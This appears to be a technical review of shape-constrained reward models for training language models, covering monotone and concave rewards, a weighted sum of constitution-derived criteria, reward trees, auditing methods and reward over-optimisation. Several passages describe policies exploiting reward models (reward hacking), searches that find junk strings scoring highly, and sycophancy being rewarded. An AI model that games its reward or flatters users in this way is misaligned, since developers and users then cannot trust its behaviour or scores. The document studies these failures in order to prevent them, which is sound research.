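The rewards rise along every row and column, so the preference is monotone. Let *h* and *g* be the transformed first and second criteria. Since (2, 1) ranks above (1, 2), *h*₂ + *g*₁ > *h*₁ + *g*₂. Likewise, (3, 2) ranks above (2, 3), so *h*₃ + *g*₂ > *h*₂ + *g*₃. Adding the inequalities and cancelling common terms gives *h*₃ + *g*₁ > *h*₁ + *g*₃. An additive model must therefore rank (3, 1) above (1, 3), but the table gives (3, 1) a reward of 4 and (1, 3) a reward of 6. Applying an increasing transformation to the total doesn't help, because it leaves the order unchanged. Ruling out interactions takes the fourth level and a longer argument of the same kind.

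Neither more data nor a finer grading scale can remove this error, but it may be small. Kitch and Shah describe it as equal to that of random guessing up to a constant factor, and the factor in their proof is large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the proof guarantees only that the mean squared error is at least about 1/4,600 when the number of levels is a multiple of four, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.5% of the scale. They also prove that for some monotone preferences, every additive model without interactions misranks at least a fixed fraction of all pairs. Determining whether these errors matter in practice requires data.

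### Simulated preferences and real ratings

Linear regression does badly when a response is only as good as its lowest criterion score. Suppose the true reward is the lower of two scores from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally common. The best linear approximation is half the sum of the two scores, minus 0.8. It gives 2.2 to both a response scored (5, 1), whose true reward is 1, and one scored (3, 3), whose true reward is 3. Training a policy on the linear reward would therefore not favor the balanced response.

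Kitch and Shah simulated preferences of this kind with two criteria, five levels and noisy ratings. With 50 ratings, linear regression had about 1.2 times the error of their method. Linear regression stopped improving at around 400 ratings, and at 1,000 its error was over 13 times that of their method. When the true preference was linear, the two methods performed almost equally well, even with 50 ratings.

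Most of the advantage at 1,000 ratings probably comes from dropping the linear formula, not from imposing monotonicity. With about 40 ratings for each combination, simply averaging them would give an error of about 0.001 on their scale from 0 to 1. In the equal-weight case above, the best linear function has an error of 0.014.

The simulations also included a preference that raises each of the two scores to a power between 1 and 2, then multiplies the results. Like the product of thoroughness and brevity, this reward is monotone but not concave. Kitch and Shah's method clearly beat linear regression here too. A concave fit would have wrongly assumed concavity.

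Kitch and Shah ran a test on real people's ratings, using four sets of Tripadvisor hotel reviews, each with 197,031 to 371,185 reviews. Guests had rated value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service, sleep quality and the stay overall from 1 to 5 stars. Part of the prediction error comes from guests who give the same six ratings but different overall scores. Kitch and Shah estimated this noise by finding the lowest error that any monotone function could achieve on the test reviews, and called the rest reducible error.

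| Reviews | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, Kitch and Shah | Reducible error, linear | Reducible error, Kitch and Shah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guests, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business trips | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

The method cut reducible error by 54% to 69%, but prediction error by only 8% to 12%. For all guests, the typical error in predicting an overall rating fell from 0.49 to 0.47 stars. The gain is modest for predicting the next review, but it matters more for a reward because a policy can exploit a systematic error.

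These datasets are also far larger than most developers could collect from paid judges. Kitch and Shah tried the method on 3,850 expert ratings of robot designs, with two criteria, and found no improvement over linear regression. For a subgroup with only 89 ratings, the purely linear model did best in validation. A few hundred judgments may therefore support nothing more complex than a monotone weighted sum.

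The fitted functions give mixed evidence about concavity. With the other hotel criteria held at 3 stars, the curves for service, location and value were generally concave. Going from 1 to 2 stars helped a lot, but going from 4 to 5 made almost no difference. In reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, by contrast, an extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to a paper's overall rating when its other scores were 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. If these averages hold throughout, raising all three criteria from 1 to 2 adds about 1.2 points and raising them all from 3 to 4 adds about 3.6. No concave function allows this, but a monotone function can fit both the hotel and the paper ratings.

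Neural networks can also fit monotone functions. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* that a network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. They built such networks into the internal layers of a small language model, not into a reward. In Kitch and Shah's simulations, a monotone network did about as well as their method on two kinds of preference, but much worse when preferences depended only on the worst-scoring criterion.

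### A weighted sum of 89 criteria

Isotonic regression would constrain very little with dozens of criteria. Gaebler and colleagues use a weighted sum instead. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a grading scale and the passage it is based on. One criterion, for example, measures wavering when a user argues for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits, from 0 (none) to 2 (treating the argument as potentially decisive). AI agents graded sample responses repeatedly and revised criteria that gave inconsistent results.

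Many of the 329 criteria describe behaviour that hardly ever came up in the experiments. To reduce grading, Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 of them, those whose scores varied enough to be informative and any others they planned to adjust.

They ran the experiments on three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded candidate responses to four kinds of prompt: political questions, harmful requests, requests for feedback on a piece of work, and requests for a job recommendation. It also ranked the candidates. With the whole constitution in view, it picked the best response to a prompt, then the best of the rest, and so on. The reward of a response with scores φ is

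$$r = \beta_1\varphi_1 + \beta_2\varphi_2 + \dots + \beta_{89}\varphi_{89}$$

Gaebler and colleagues chose the weights β that make the rankings most probable under the Plackett-Luce model, in which the chance of picking a response next from those that remain is proportional to *e*^*r*. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

For each model, 800 rankings of two to nine responses, or about 3,200 successive choices, were enough to fit the 89 weights. An AI made all of these choices. Grading took far more work, with Gemma alone assigning about 2.35 million grades. A reward built from criteria may therefore need few preference judgments, but only because the scores come from separate grading.

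Gaebler and colleagues steered the models' behaviour by changing selected weights, picking the highest-scoring candidate for each training prompt, and fine-tuning the models to imitate those candidates. Putting more weight on conservative arguments and less on liberal ones made all three models more conservative, even on topics left out of training. Putting more weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful, but also more harmful.

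### Weights with the intended sign

If a reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores, raising one score by a point changes the reward by that criterion's weight. The reward is therefore monotone if every desirable criterion has a weight of zero or more and every undesirable one has a weight of zero or less. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a second version of their reward with this constraint, but left the weights on liberal and conservative arguments free because neither criterion has a desirable direction. For the other criteria, this is a monotone constraint on a linear reward, and Kitch and Shah's method imposes the same constraint when λ is infinite.

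Sycophancy shows why the sign of a weight matters. The constitution discourages it, but the unconstrained reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The mistake was visible in the list of weights, and Gaebler and colleagues corrected it by adding a penalty. They also penalised slanting answers against what the user wants to hear, which a penalty on sycophancy alone might have encouraged.

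They measured the effect by asking the trained models to rate the same piece of work twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including for a type of writing that was not in the training data. Some gap remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because some sycophantic responses were mistakenly given low sycophancy scores and so escaped the penalty. A monotone reward is monotone only in the measured scores, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the grading.

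A sign constraint would have ruled out a positive weight on sycophancy, but it would not have removed whatever led Gemma to rank sycophantic responses highly. The weights on other criteria that tend to accompany sycophancy could still reflect some of that preference. Gaebler and colleagues found similar results with the sign-constrained and unconstrained rewards.

The constraint also made little difference in their test of gender bias. They took pairs of job recommendations in which one recommendation matched a gender stereotype, and switched some preferences to favour the stereotype. They fitted criterion-based rewards and five neural reward models to the altered data. As they altered more preferences, models trained with the neural rewards made many more stereotypical recommendations for both jobs and films. Models trained with the criterion-based rewards changed little, with or without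 the sign constraint.

The choice of inputs explains this better than the shape of the function. The criteria measure whether a response treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so the reward cannot directly favour the stereotype, whatever the signs of its weights. The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the criterion-based reward to 200 altered pairs and 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, but fine-tuned the neural models on 400 altered pairs alone. The unaltered rankings may have helped keep the weights stable.

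Much of the control that these rewards offer comes from restricting them to named criteria. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) instead added four named features, including response length and toxicity, to neural reward models that also read the text. The models became better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, with scores rising from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But their design doesn't prevent the reward from rising with toxicity, and the network can still reward unnamed properties.

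Even when the signs are right, the sizes of the weights can mislead. Kitch and Shah give an example with two yes/no criteria. A response that meets only the first is worth 0.25, one that meets only the second is worth 0, and one that meets both is worth 1. If the data contain no response that meets only the second criterion, linear regression gives the first a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 0.75. The second criterion then looks three times as important as the first, even though a response that meets only the second is worth 0.

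Grading can also distort how much each criterion influences the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that an AI judge separates good from bad responses by a wide margin on some criteria and a narrow margin on others. If responses that meet one criterion score an average of 20 points higher on it than responses that don't, and the gap for another criterion is 4 points, equal weights give the first criterion five times the influence.

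Rescaling every criterion so that the gaps are equal can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this for one judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a narrow gap also stretches the noise in it. Of the methods they compared, the one that gave the best rankings was limiting each criterion's score to a range estimated from the current group of responses. The resulting reward is still monotone, but each criterion's contribution is flat, then rises, then is flat again, so it is neither convex nor concave, though it would be concave with only an upper limit.

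### Training on the policy's own responses

Gaebler and colleagues state several limits. They adjusted only a few of the criteria, grading errors can affect both the weights and the choice of training responses, and training may push a model towards undesirable behaviour that no criterion covers. The most important limit is that they selected responses from fixed pools and did no on-policy optimisation, in which the policy keeps writing new responses and learns from their rewards. A policy that writes thousands of new responses can find one that gets a high score without deserving it, while a pool of a few candidates may contain none. Other researchers have shown that policies do exploit criterion-based rewards.

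Two of the methods in this section have on-policy results, both using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy generates several responses to each prompt and is trained to make those with above-average rewards more likely. Fan and colleagues report that their method of limiting scores gave the best result on a writing benchmark among the rewards they compared.

The other method guarantees monotonicity without using a weighted sum. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat yes/no criteria like exam questions. Each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a positive number *a* for how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality *z* meets the criterion with probability

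$$\Phi\left(a(z - b)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts and a normal prior. Yazdani and colleagues prove that meeting one more criterion always raises this reward if the other verdicts and the values of *a* and *b* stay the same. Two responses that meet equally many criteria can still get different rewards, depending on which ones they meet.

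They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with this reward and with a weighted sum. Averaged over four datasets, the model trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria. The evidence is limited because they trained each version only once, and the share of criteria met doesn't measure faults that the criteria don't cover. The method also assumes that all the criteria indicate a single underlying quality. This assumption fits a medical answer with a checklist of required facts better than a trade-off between helpfulness and harm.

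### What a concave fit would add

In a weighted sum, criteria trade off against each other at fixed rates, so a high enough score on one can make up for a failure on another. Gaebler and colleagues could prevent this only by giving a criterion infinite weight, which means choosing the responses that score best on that criterion and using everything else to break ties. A concave reward allows cases between fixed tradeoffs and this strict priority.

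Suppose accuracy *a* and clarity *c* each run from 0 to 4. The weighted sum 2*a* + 2*c* gives 8 both to (4, 0) and to (2, 2). A reward with two planes,

$$\min(3a + c,\; a + 3c)$$

also gives 8 to (2, 2), but only 4 to (4, 0). The lower score counts three times as much as the higher one, so neither criterion can fully replace the other. Returns also diminish. With clarity fixed at 2, raising accuracy from 0 to 4 one point at a time adds 3, 3, 1 and 1. All the weights in both planes are positive, so the reward is still monotone. The concave Bradley-Terry fit can produce rewards of this type if the developer requires every slope to be zero or positive.

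Adding concavity to monotonicity also narrows the range of possible predictions. In the isotonic example, monotonicity alone allows any reward from 2 to 4.5 for the response at (1, 1). That response lies halfway between the responses at (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose fitted rewards are 4.5 and 3, so concavity raises the lower limit to their average, 3.75.

For undesirable behaviour, concavity means that each further step lowers the reward by at least as much as the last. This seems reasonable for increasingly dangerous instructions, but less so for dishonesty, if the first lie destroys most of a user's trust. A developer would have to consider whether concavity suits each criterion, whereas the sign of the criterion's effect on the reward is usually obvious.

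*Focal Reward* (2026) has a similar aim but does not use a concave function. It estimates how close each criterion is to being fully satisfied and reweights the criteria so that training does not concentrate on those the policy already meets. This resembles diminishing returns, but the weights depend on the policy's progress, so the reward for a given response can change during training.

Concavity is useful only with graded scores, because some concave function fits any set of yes/no labels. Gaebler and colleagues' scales include some from 0 to 2 and some from 0 to 4, which leaves two to four steps to detect curvature. A reward with three planes over 89 criteria would also need about three times as many weights as a single plane, and 800 rankings may not be enough to fit them.

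One possible compromise is to add up related criteria first. Gaebler and colleagues' criteria fall into eight families, such as honesty and avoiding harm. A developer could compute a weighted sum within each family, using weights with the intended signs, and then fit a concave, monotone function of the eight totals. The result would be concave and monotone in all the original scores, because the totals are linear in them. Three planes over eight totals have only 27 coefficients. Criteria within a family could still offset one another at a fixed rate, but a high total for helpfulness would no longer necessarily make up for a bad one on avoiding harm.

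## What an auditor can check in each kind of reward model

Before a developer trains a policy against a reward model, an auditor might ask what raises the score of a given response, what would score highest, whether an undesirable property can ever raise the score, and what changes if the developer edits one part of the model. Researchers mostly have to answer these questions for neural networks by experiment, one example at a time. When a reward is made of a few regions or planes, an auditor can often look up the answer or get it by solving a small optimisation problem.

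### Neural reward models

Tools for explaining a single score are still unreliable. In Nadaf's analysis, the components that contribute most to a score are often not the ones that affect it most. For one pair of responses on helpfulness, the Skywork model's largest contributions came from its last three layers (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9), but swapping activity between the two responses had its three largest effects in the first two layers (30.3, 11.5 and 6.1). Testing every component this way takes about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf tested only one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The weak correlations between contributions and effects are therefore based on three pairs per model, although Nadaf computed contributions for roughly 695.

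Nadaf also tested the effect of named concepts by adding a direction associated with each concept to the network's internal numbers. In the Skywork model, the direction for confidence raised the score by 0.77 per unit and the direction for hedging raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so the two directions probably share something that has little to do with either. An auditor could also reach the opposite conclusion about confidence with a different method, because a separate test comparing more and less confident responses suggested that the same model penalises confidence, although that test used only two pairs.

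In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two responses and name, in plain words, behaviours that could explain the difference in score. They test each explanation by rewriting the responses, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. The best explainer for each of three reward models passed both tests only 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some failures, but an auditor could not rely on an untested explanation.

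An auditor can find the highest-scoring response with certainty only if responses are very short. Christian and colleagues could score every one-token response, but a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 65 billion two-token responses. For longer responses they used a search that repeatedly swaps individual tokens to raise the score. This can find bad responses that score highly, but it can't prove that no other response scores higher. In the smallest of their ten models, "LOVE" was the best one-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, with a score of 4.6. The search then found "\*\* LOVE \*\*", which adds only formatting marks but scored 9.0. When they dropped the request for a one-word answer and asked for the best thing ever, the search reached 9.7 with a barely grammatical string that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

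An auditor can show with one example that an undesirable property can raise the score, but can't rule this out with any number of examples. Christian and colleagues found that in eight of the ten models, more common words tended to score higher as answers to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", even after controlling for how positive or negative the words were. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more targeted search using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers used these features to write text that exploited a preference model's score. This did not work for every feature, and the features did not explain all the differences in reward.

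Editing a neural reward model also takes trial and error. Nadaf suggests subtracting an unwanted concept's direction from the weights that produce the final score, but has not tested this. If directions overlap as much as those for confidence and hedging seem to, the edit would also change how the model scores other properties. He and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on pairs of responses after adding a superficial feature to the worse one. They report that this reduced reward hacking on benchmarks and largely preserved the model's general ability to judge responses. But retraining can change the score of any response, so the auditor would have to repeat the audit.

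### A small tree on top of a network

One compromise is to keep the network and make only the last step readable. Li (2025) used a network with 27 billion parameters to rate each response on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A decision tree then predicts which of two responses people prefer, using at most three tests of the differences between their ratings. The combined model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 94.3 for the network Li started from, so the readable last step did not obviously reduce accuracy.

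The tree mainly compares the two responses' helpfulness ratings, and it doesn't show why the network gave those ratings. Li's trees were more informative about other judges. When Li fitted them to people's choices and to GPT-4o's, using human ratings as inputs, both trees split on helpfulness first. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B split on verbosity first, which made that model's bias towards long answers easy to see.

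A tree that compares pairs also gives no score to a single response, and there may be no best response. Suppose a tree picks the more helpful response unless the two differ in helpfulness by 0.03 or less, in which case it picks the more correct one. Response A has a helpfulness of 2.00 and a correctness of 3, B has 2.02 and 2, and C has 2.04 and 1. The tree ranks A above B and B above C because of correctness, but C above A because of helpfulness.

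### Reward trees

A reward tree avoids this problem by giving each region of situations its own reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced the method, and Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, improved it. For a simulated aircraft, it has four stages:

1. Estimate a total score for each flight from pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
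2. Spread each flight's score evenly over its time steps. The reward of a region is the average of these per-step scores over all the steps that fall in it.
3. Split a region at some value of one input, choosing the split that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. Repeat until no split helps or the tree reaches a size limit.
4. Merge regions again, undoing the least useful splits first, and keep the tree with the best balance between errors and size.

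For example, suppose two flights of 20 steps each have total scores of 20 and 0. If a region contains six steps from the better flight and two from the worse one, its reward is 0.75.

An auditor can answer all four audit questions directly from a tree like this. The path through the tree shows why a situation gets its reward, and the region with the highest number contains the situations that score highest. To check whether an undesirable property can raise the reward, the auditor compares the regions on either side of each threshold for that property. Changing one region's number doesn't change the reward anywhere else.

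*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes the aircraft tests in detail. The tree could use 30 inputs, such as altitude and distance to another jet. A formula for each task, rather than a pilot, supplied 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, which made it possible to measure how much worse a policy does when trained on a learned reward. In the table, 0% means the policy did as well as one trained on the formula itself, and 100% means it did no better than random actions.

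| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Chasing another jet | −3.0% | 4.0% |
| Landing | 1.4% | 5.0% |

These are medians of ten runs, with trees of about 20 regions. Using trees reduced performance slightly. They did not do much worse when the formula gave the wrong answer up to about 20% of the time, or when there were only 250 comparisons. For formation flying and landing, the trees predicted the comparisons better than the networks did, but the resulting policies were worse, so accuracy on comparisons is an imperfect guide to how good a reward is for training.

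The best tree for the chasing task had 17 regions. It had the correct minimum altitude of 50, and the policy broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights, but reading the tree revealed several faults. Its lowest threshold for distance to the other jet was 43.3, although the formula's ideal distance was 20. It also used inputs that the formula ignored. One region's reward came from a single time step of one good flight, at a distance of more than 73. Bewley and colleagues could trace such numbers back to the evidence. For example, the low reward for flying below the altitude limit came from 30 time steps in four flights. In all 49 comparisons between one of these flights and a flight that visited the neighbouring region, the formula ranked the other flight higher.

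Trees learned from people's judgments had worse faults. Bewley and Lecue collected preferences from 62 people on four simulated tasks, and the method failed on two. In one, a car was supposed to drive to a goal but sometimes drove straight ahead when the goal was behind it. The tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most successful runs the goal was also on the right, so staying in the corridor was correlated with success. Reading the tree explained the failure, but Bewley and Lecue read it only after the policy had failed.

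### Faults found before training

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, found faults in a reward before training a policy on it. Each branching point in a differentiable decision tree assigns probabilities to going left and right, so the tree can be trained like a neural network. The reward can be the average of all the leaves' values, weighted by their probabilities, or the value of the most probable leaf alone.

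In CartPole, a policy must keep a pole upright on a moving cart and keep the cart within a stretch of track. The pole usually fell long before the cart left the track, so the comparisons contained little information about the cart's position. Kalra and Brown could see that the learned tree's three branching points depended mostly on the pole's angle and set no clear limit on position. Under normal conditions, policies trained on this reward averaged 191 and 200 out of 200 for the two kinds of output. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted track, the averages fell to 9 and 8, compared with 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. A neural reward had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could discover it only by training a policy.

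They found another fault in a reward tree for Beam Rider, a video game in which the player shoots enemy ships. The screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys a ship and when the player loses a life. The tree gave no reward for situations with the flash, and policies trained on it moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Policies trained on a neural reward did the same, but again the fault had not been visible in the network beforehand.

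Larger trees were harder to read. Kalra and Brown could follow a tree with three branching points that distinguished images of the digits 0 to 3, but found it hard to say exactly how a deeper tree for 0 to 9 worked. In both video games, the best tree results came from averaging over all the end points, so an auditor can't trace a reward to a few decisions. Typical scores were still lower than with a neural reward, at 29 versus 49 in Breakout and 95 versus 255 in Beam Rider.

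In all these studies, the people who read the trees had built them and knew what the policy was supposed to do. Kalra and Brown also knew in advance that the CartPole data were biased. None of the studies tested whether an outside auditor would notice the same faults, or how often an auditor would approve a faulty tree.

### Min-affine rewards

A reward tree is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries. A min-affine reward changes linearly within each region and has no jumps. Because it is concave, an auditor can check some properties over the whole range of scores at once.

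As an invented example, suppose a reward depends on accuracy *a*, clarity *c* and sycophancy *s*, each from 0 to 4:

$$r = \min(3a + c - 2s,\; a + 3c + s)$$

We call these the accuracy plane and the clarity plane. The clarity plane is faulty because its weight on sycophancy is positive. The table shows what happens to a response with accuracy 4 and clarity 1 as it becomes more sycophantic.

| Sycophancy | Accuracy plane | Clarity plane | Reward |
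|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

**What raises the score of this response?** The lowest plane determines the reward, so its slopes are the weights that apply to the response. If the response has no sycophancy, the lowest plane is the clarity plane, on which one more point of clarity adds 3 and one more point of sycophancy adds 1. The reward is never above any of the planes, so no rewrite, however large, can raise the score by more than the clarity plane predicts, whereas a neural network's local weights give no such limit.

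**What would score highest?** If linear inequalities describe the set *S* of criterion scores that the auditor wants to consider, the answer comes from a linear programme:

$$\max_{x \in S,\; t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le w_k^{\top}x + b_k \ \text{ for every plane } k$$

Here *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the slopes and constant of plane *k*. A standard solver finds the highest score and a set of criterion scores that reaches it. In the example, the maximum over the full range is 16, for a response with perfect accuracy and clarity and no sycophancy, which looks fine. But if the policy can't get more than 1 for clarity, the maximum is 9, for a response with a sycophancy of 2. An auditor should therefore also solve the problem for only the responses that a weak policy can write.

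An undesirable property can never raise the score if its slope is zero or negative in every plane, because the minimum of several functions that never rise also never rises. With 27 planes, the auditor checks 27 signs. A positive slope matters only if its plane is the lowest somewhere, which the auditor can check by using another linear programme to find the point where that plane is furthest below all the others.

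**What changes if the developer edits one part?** Suppose the developer sets the clarity plane's weight on sycophancy to zero. This lowers the plane by *s*, so no response gains points or loses more than 4, and responses without sycophancy keep their scores. In general, if an edit moves one plane by at most δ, no reward changes by more than δ. If the edit only lowers rewards, as here, the ideal policy under a KL penalty β changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most *e*^(δ/β). If the edit raises some rewards and lowers others, the limit is *e*^(2δ/β). Even the first limit is useful only for small edits. When β is 0.1, it is 2.7 for a δ of 0.1 and 55 for a δ of 0.4.

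Most of these checks would also work for an input-convex neural network with its sign flipped. It is also concave, so an auditor could find its maximum reliably, and suitable restrictions on its weights would guarantee that an undesirable property never raises the score. But unlike the network, a short list of planes can be read by a person, who may notice faults that nobody thought to test for.

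The length of the list depends mainly on the number of criteria. With 10,000 scored responses and CAP's default settings, there are at most about 27 planes. Each plane has one slope per criterion and a constant, so 27 planes take 162 numbers for 5 criteria and 2,430 for 89. A careful reader could go through 162 numbers in an afternoon, but would probably need software to find anything odd among 2,430. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the information about people's preferences in six widely studied RLHF datasets, which gives some reason to hope for short lists. Ten criteria would need 297 numbers, but the preferences those concepts leave out might include the ones an auditor most needs to see.

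### How the numbers can mislead

The slopes do not always reflect the data and, as in the least-squares convex fit, they are least certain at its edge. If a concave fit gives rewards of 0, 3 and 4 at levels 1, 2 and 3 of some criterion, the slope at level 3 can be anything up to 1, including −50. An auditor who reads a slope of −50 might conclude that people hate any further increase, when nobody has judged one. Calculating the whole range of slopes that fit the rewards would be safer, and again takes only linear programmes.

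Criteria that rise and fall together cause a similar problem. If every response in the data has equal scores for accuracy *a* and sourcing *q*, the planes 2*a* + 2*q*, 4*a* and 5*a* − *q* all make the same predictions on that data. The first weights sourcing as much as accuracy, the second gives it no weight, and the third penalizes it. Their rewards differ only when the two scores differ, such as when a policy starts writing accurate responses without sources.

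Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show how easily this happens with additive models, which many researchers consider transparent. They generated data in which several inputs were related, then fitted one model to inputs 1, 5 and 6 and another to inputs 1, 3 and 6. The models were about equally accurate, with typical prediction errors of 0.528 and 0.539, but they would lead a reader to different conclusions about which inputs mattered. The second model used input 3 even though that input had no direct effect on the outcome.

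Another of their examples happens to be a min-affine function, min(*x*₁, *x*₂) − 0.1*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂, with two closely correlated inputs. An additive model must give each input its own curve, and these curves did not make the inputs' effects clear. Written as planes, the function is the minimum of 0.9*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂ and 0.9*x*₂ − 0.1*x*₁, which shows that only the lower input helps. Planes can therefore be easier to read than curves, provided the fitting method finds the right ones.

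CAP may not find the same planes twice, because it chooses one cut at a time and a small change in the data can alter an early cut and everything that follows from it. Two fits could then make similar predictions with very different planes. Li dealt with this problem in trees by fitting 100 trees to reshuffled data for each judge and averaging how much each rating mattered. For a min-affine reward, an auditor could refit the planes many times and trust only the conclusions that hold in nearly every fit. Refitting would show how well the data support a conclusion about people's preferences. The checks on the reward itself don't require refitting, because they hold for whichever planes the developer uses.

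The linear programme can also return criterion scores that no response can have, such as full marks for both completeness and brevity. The result is still a valid upper limit for the chosen set, but it may be far too high. Whole-number grades can also make the limit too high, though by less. If the reward is min(3*a* + *c*, *a* + 3*c*) and the two scores can't add up to more than 5, the programme gives 10 at *a* = *c* = 2.5, but the best response with whole-number grades gets 9. The auditor could consider only mixtures of scores that real responses have received. This would exclude many impossible combinations, but also any new kind of response that a policy might discover.

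The largest gap in an audit of a language model's reward is the grading of the criteria. An aircraft's altitude comes from an instrument or a simulator, but a sycophancy score usually comes from another neural network, which can miss some cases, as Gaebler and colleagues found. To check this network, the auditor would need the methods used for neural reward models, such as rewriting a response to make it more sycophantic and seeing whether its score rises. This is easier than checking a whole reward model, because each score is supposed to measure only one thing and people can grade the same responses for comparison, but with 89 criteria the auditor would have 89 scores to check.

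No one appears to have published a case of finding a fault by reading a min-affine reward with several planes. In the closest case, Gaebler and colleagues noticed and corrected a positive weight on sycophancy, but the reward amounts to a single plane with 89 slopes.

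## Whether shape constraints limit over-optimisation

Auditing a reward model can show what it rewards, but doesn't prevent over-optimisation, in which a policy's score rises while its true quality falls. Over-optimisation can happen because the reward is wrong outside its training data, because a high score on one criterion makes up for a failure on another, or because the reward omits something that people care about. Shape constraints can help with the first two problems, but only under certain conditions, and they can't help with omissions.

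### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring over-optimisation directly would be expensive because people would have to judge new responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to 100,000 comparisons from the gold model, optimised against a proxy, and tracked the gold model's score.

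They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

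α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them (it is not the KL penalty). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-*n* sampling peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses, and falls to zero at *d* = 4.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data also helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. These proxies were neural networks that took raw text as input. A function of a few criterion scores is much simpler to learn and might need fewer comparisons, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

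A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every response does no harm, because the ranking is unchanged. Random noise slows improvement in the true reward but need not reverse it. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

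How far a developer can usefully optimise also depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain in true reward is at most

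$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, the comparisons limit the gain to 3.8σ when there are 600 of them and 5.2σ when there are 300,000. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gold score grew with the amount of data roughly as the formula predicts.

Rewards are independent in this model, so comparing some responses gives no information about the others. A shape constraint assumes that rewards are related, so the bound no longer applies. If the constraint is correct, a few comparisons might support more optimisation than the formula allows, but if it is wrong, we may confidently move the policy in a bad direction.

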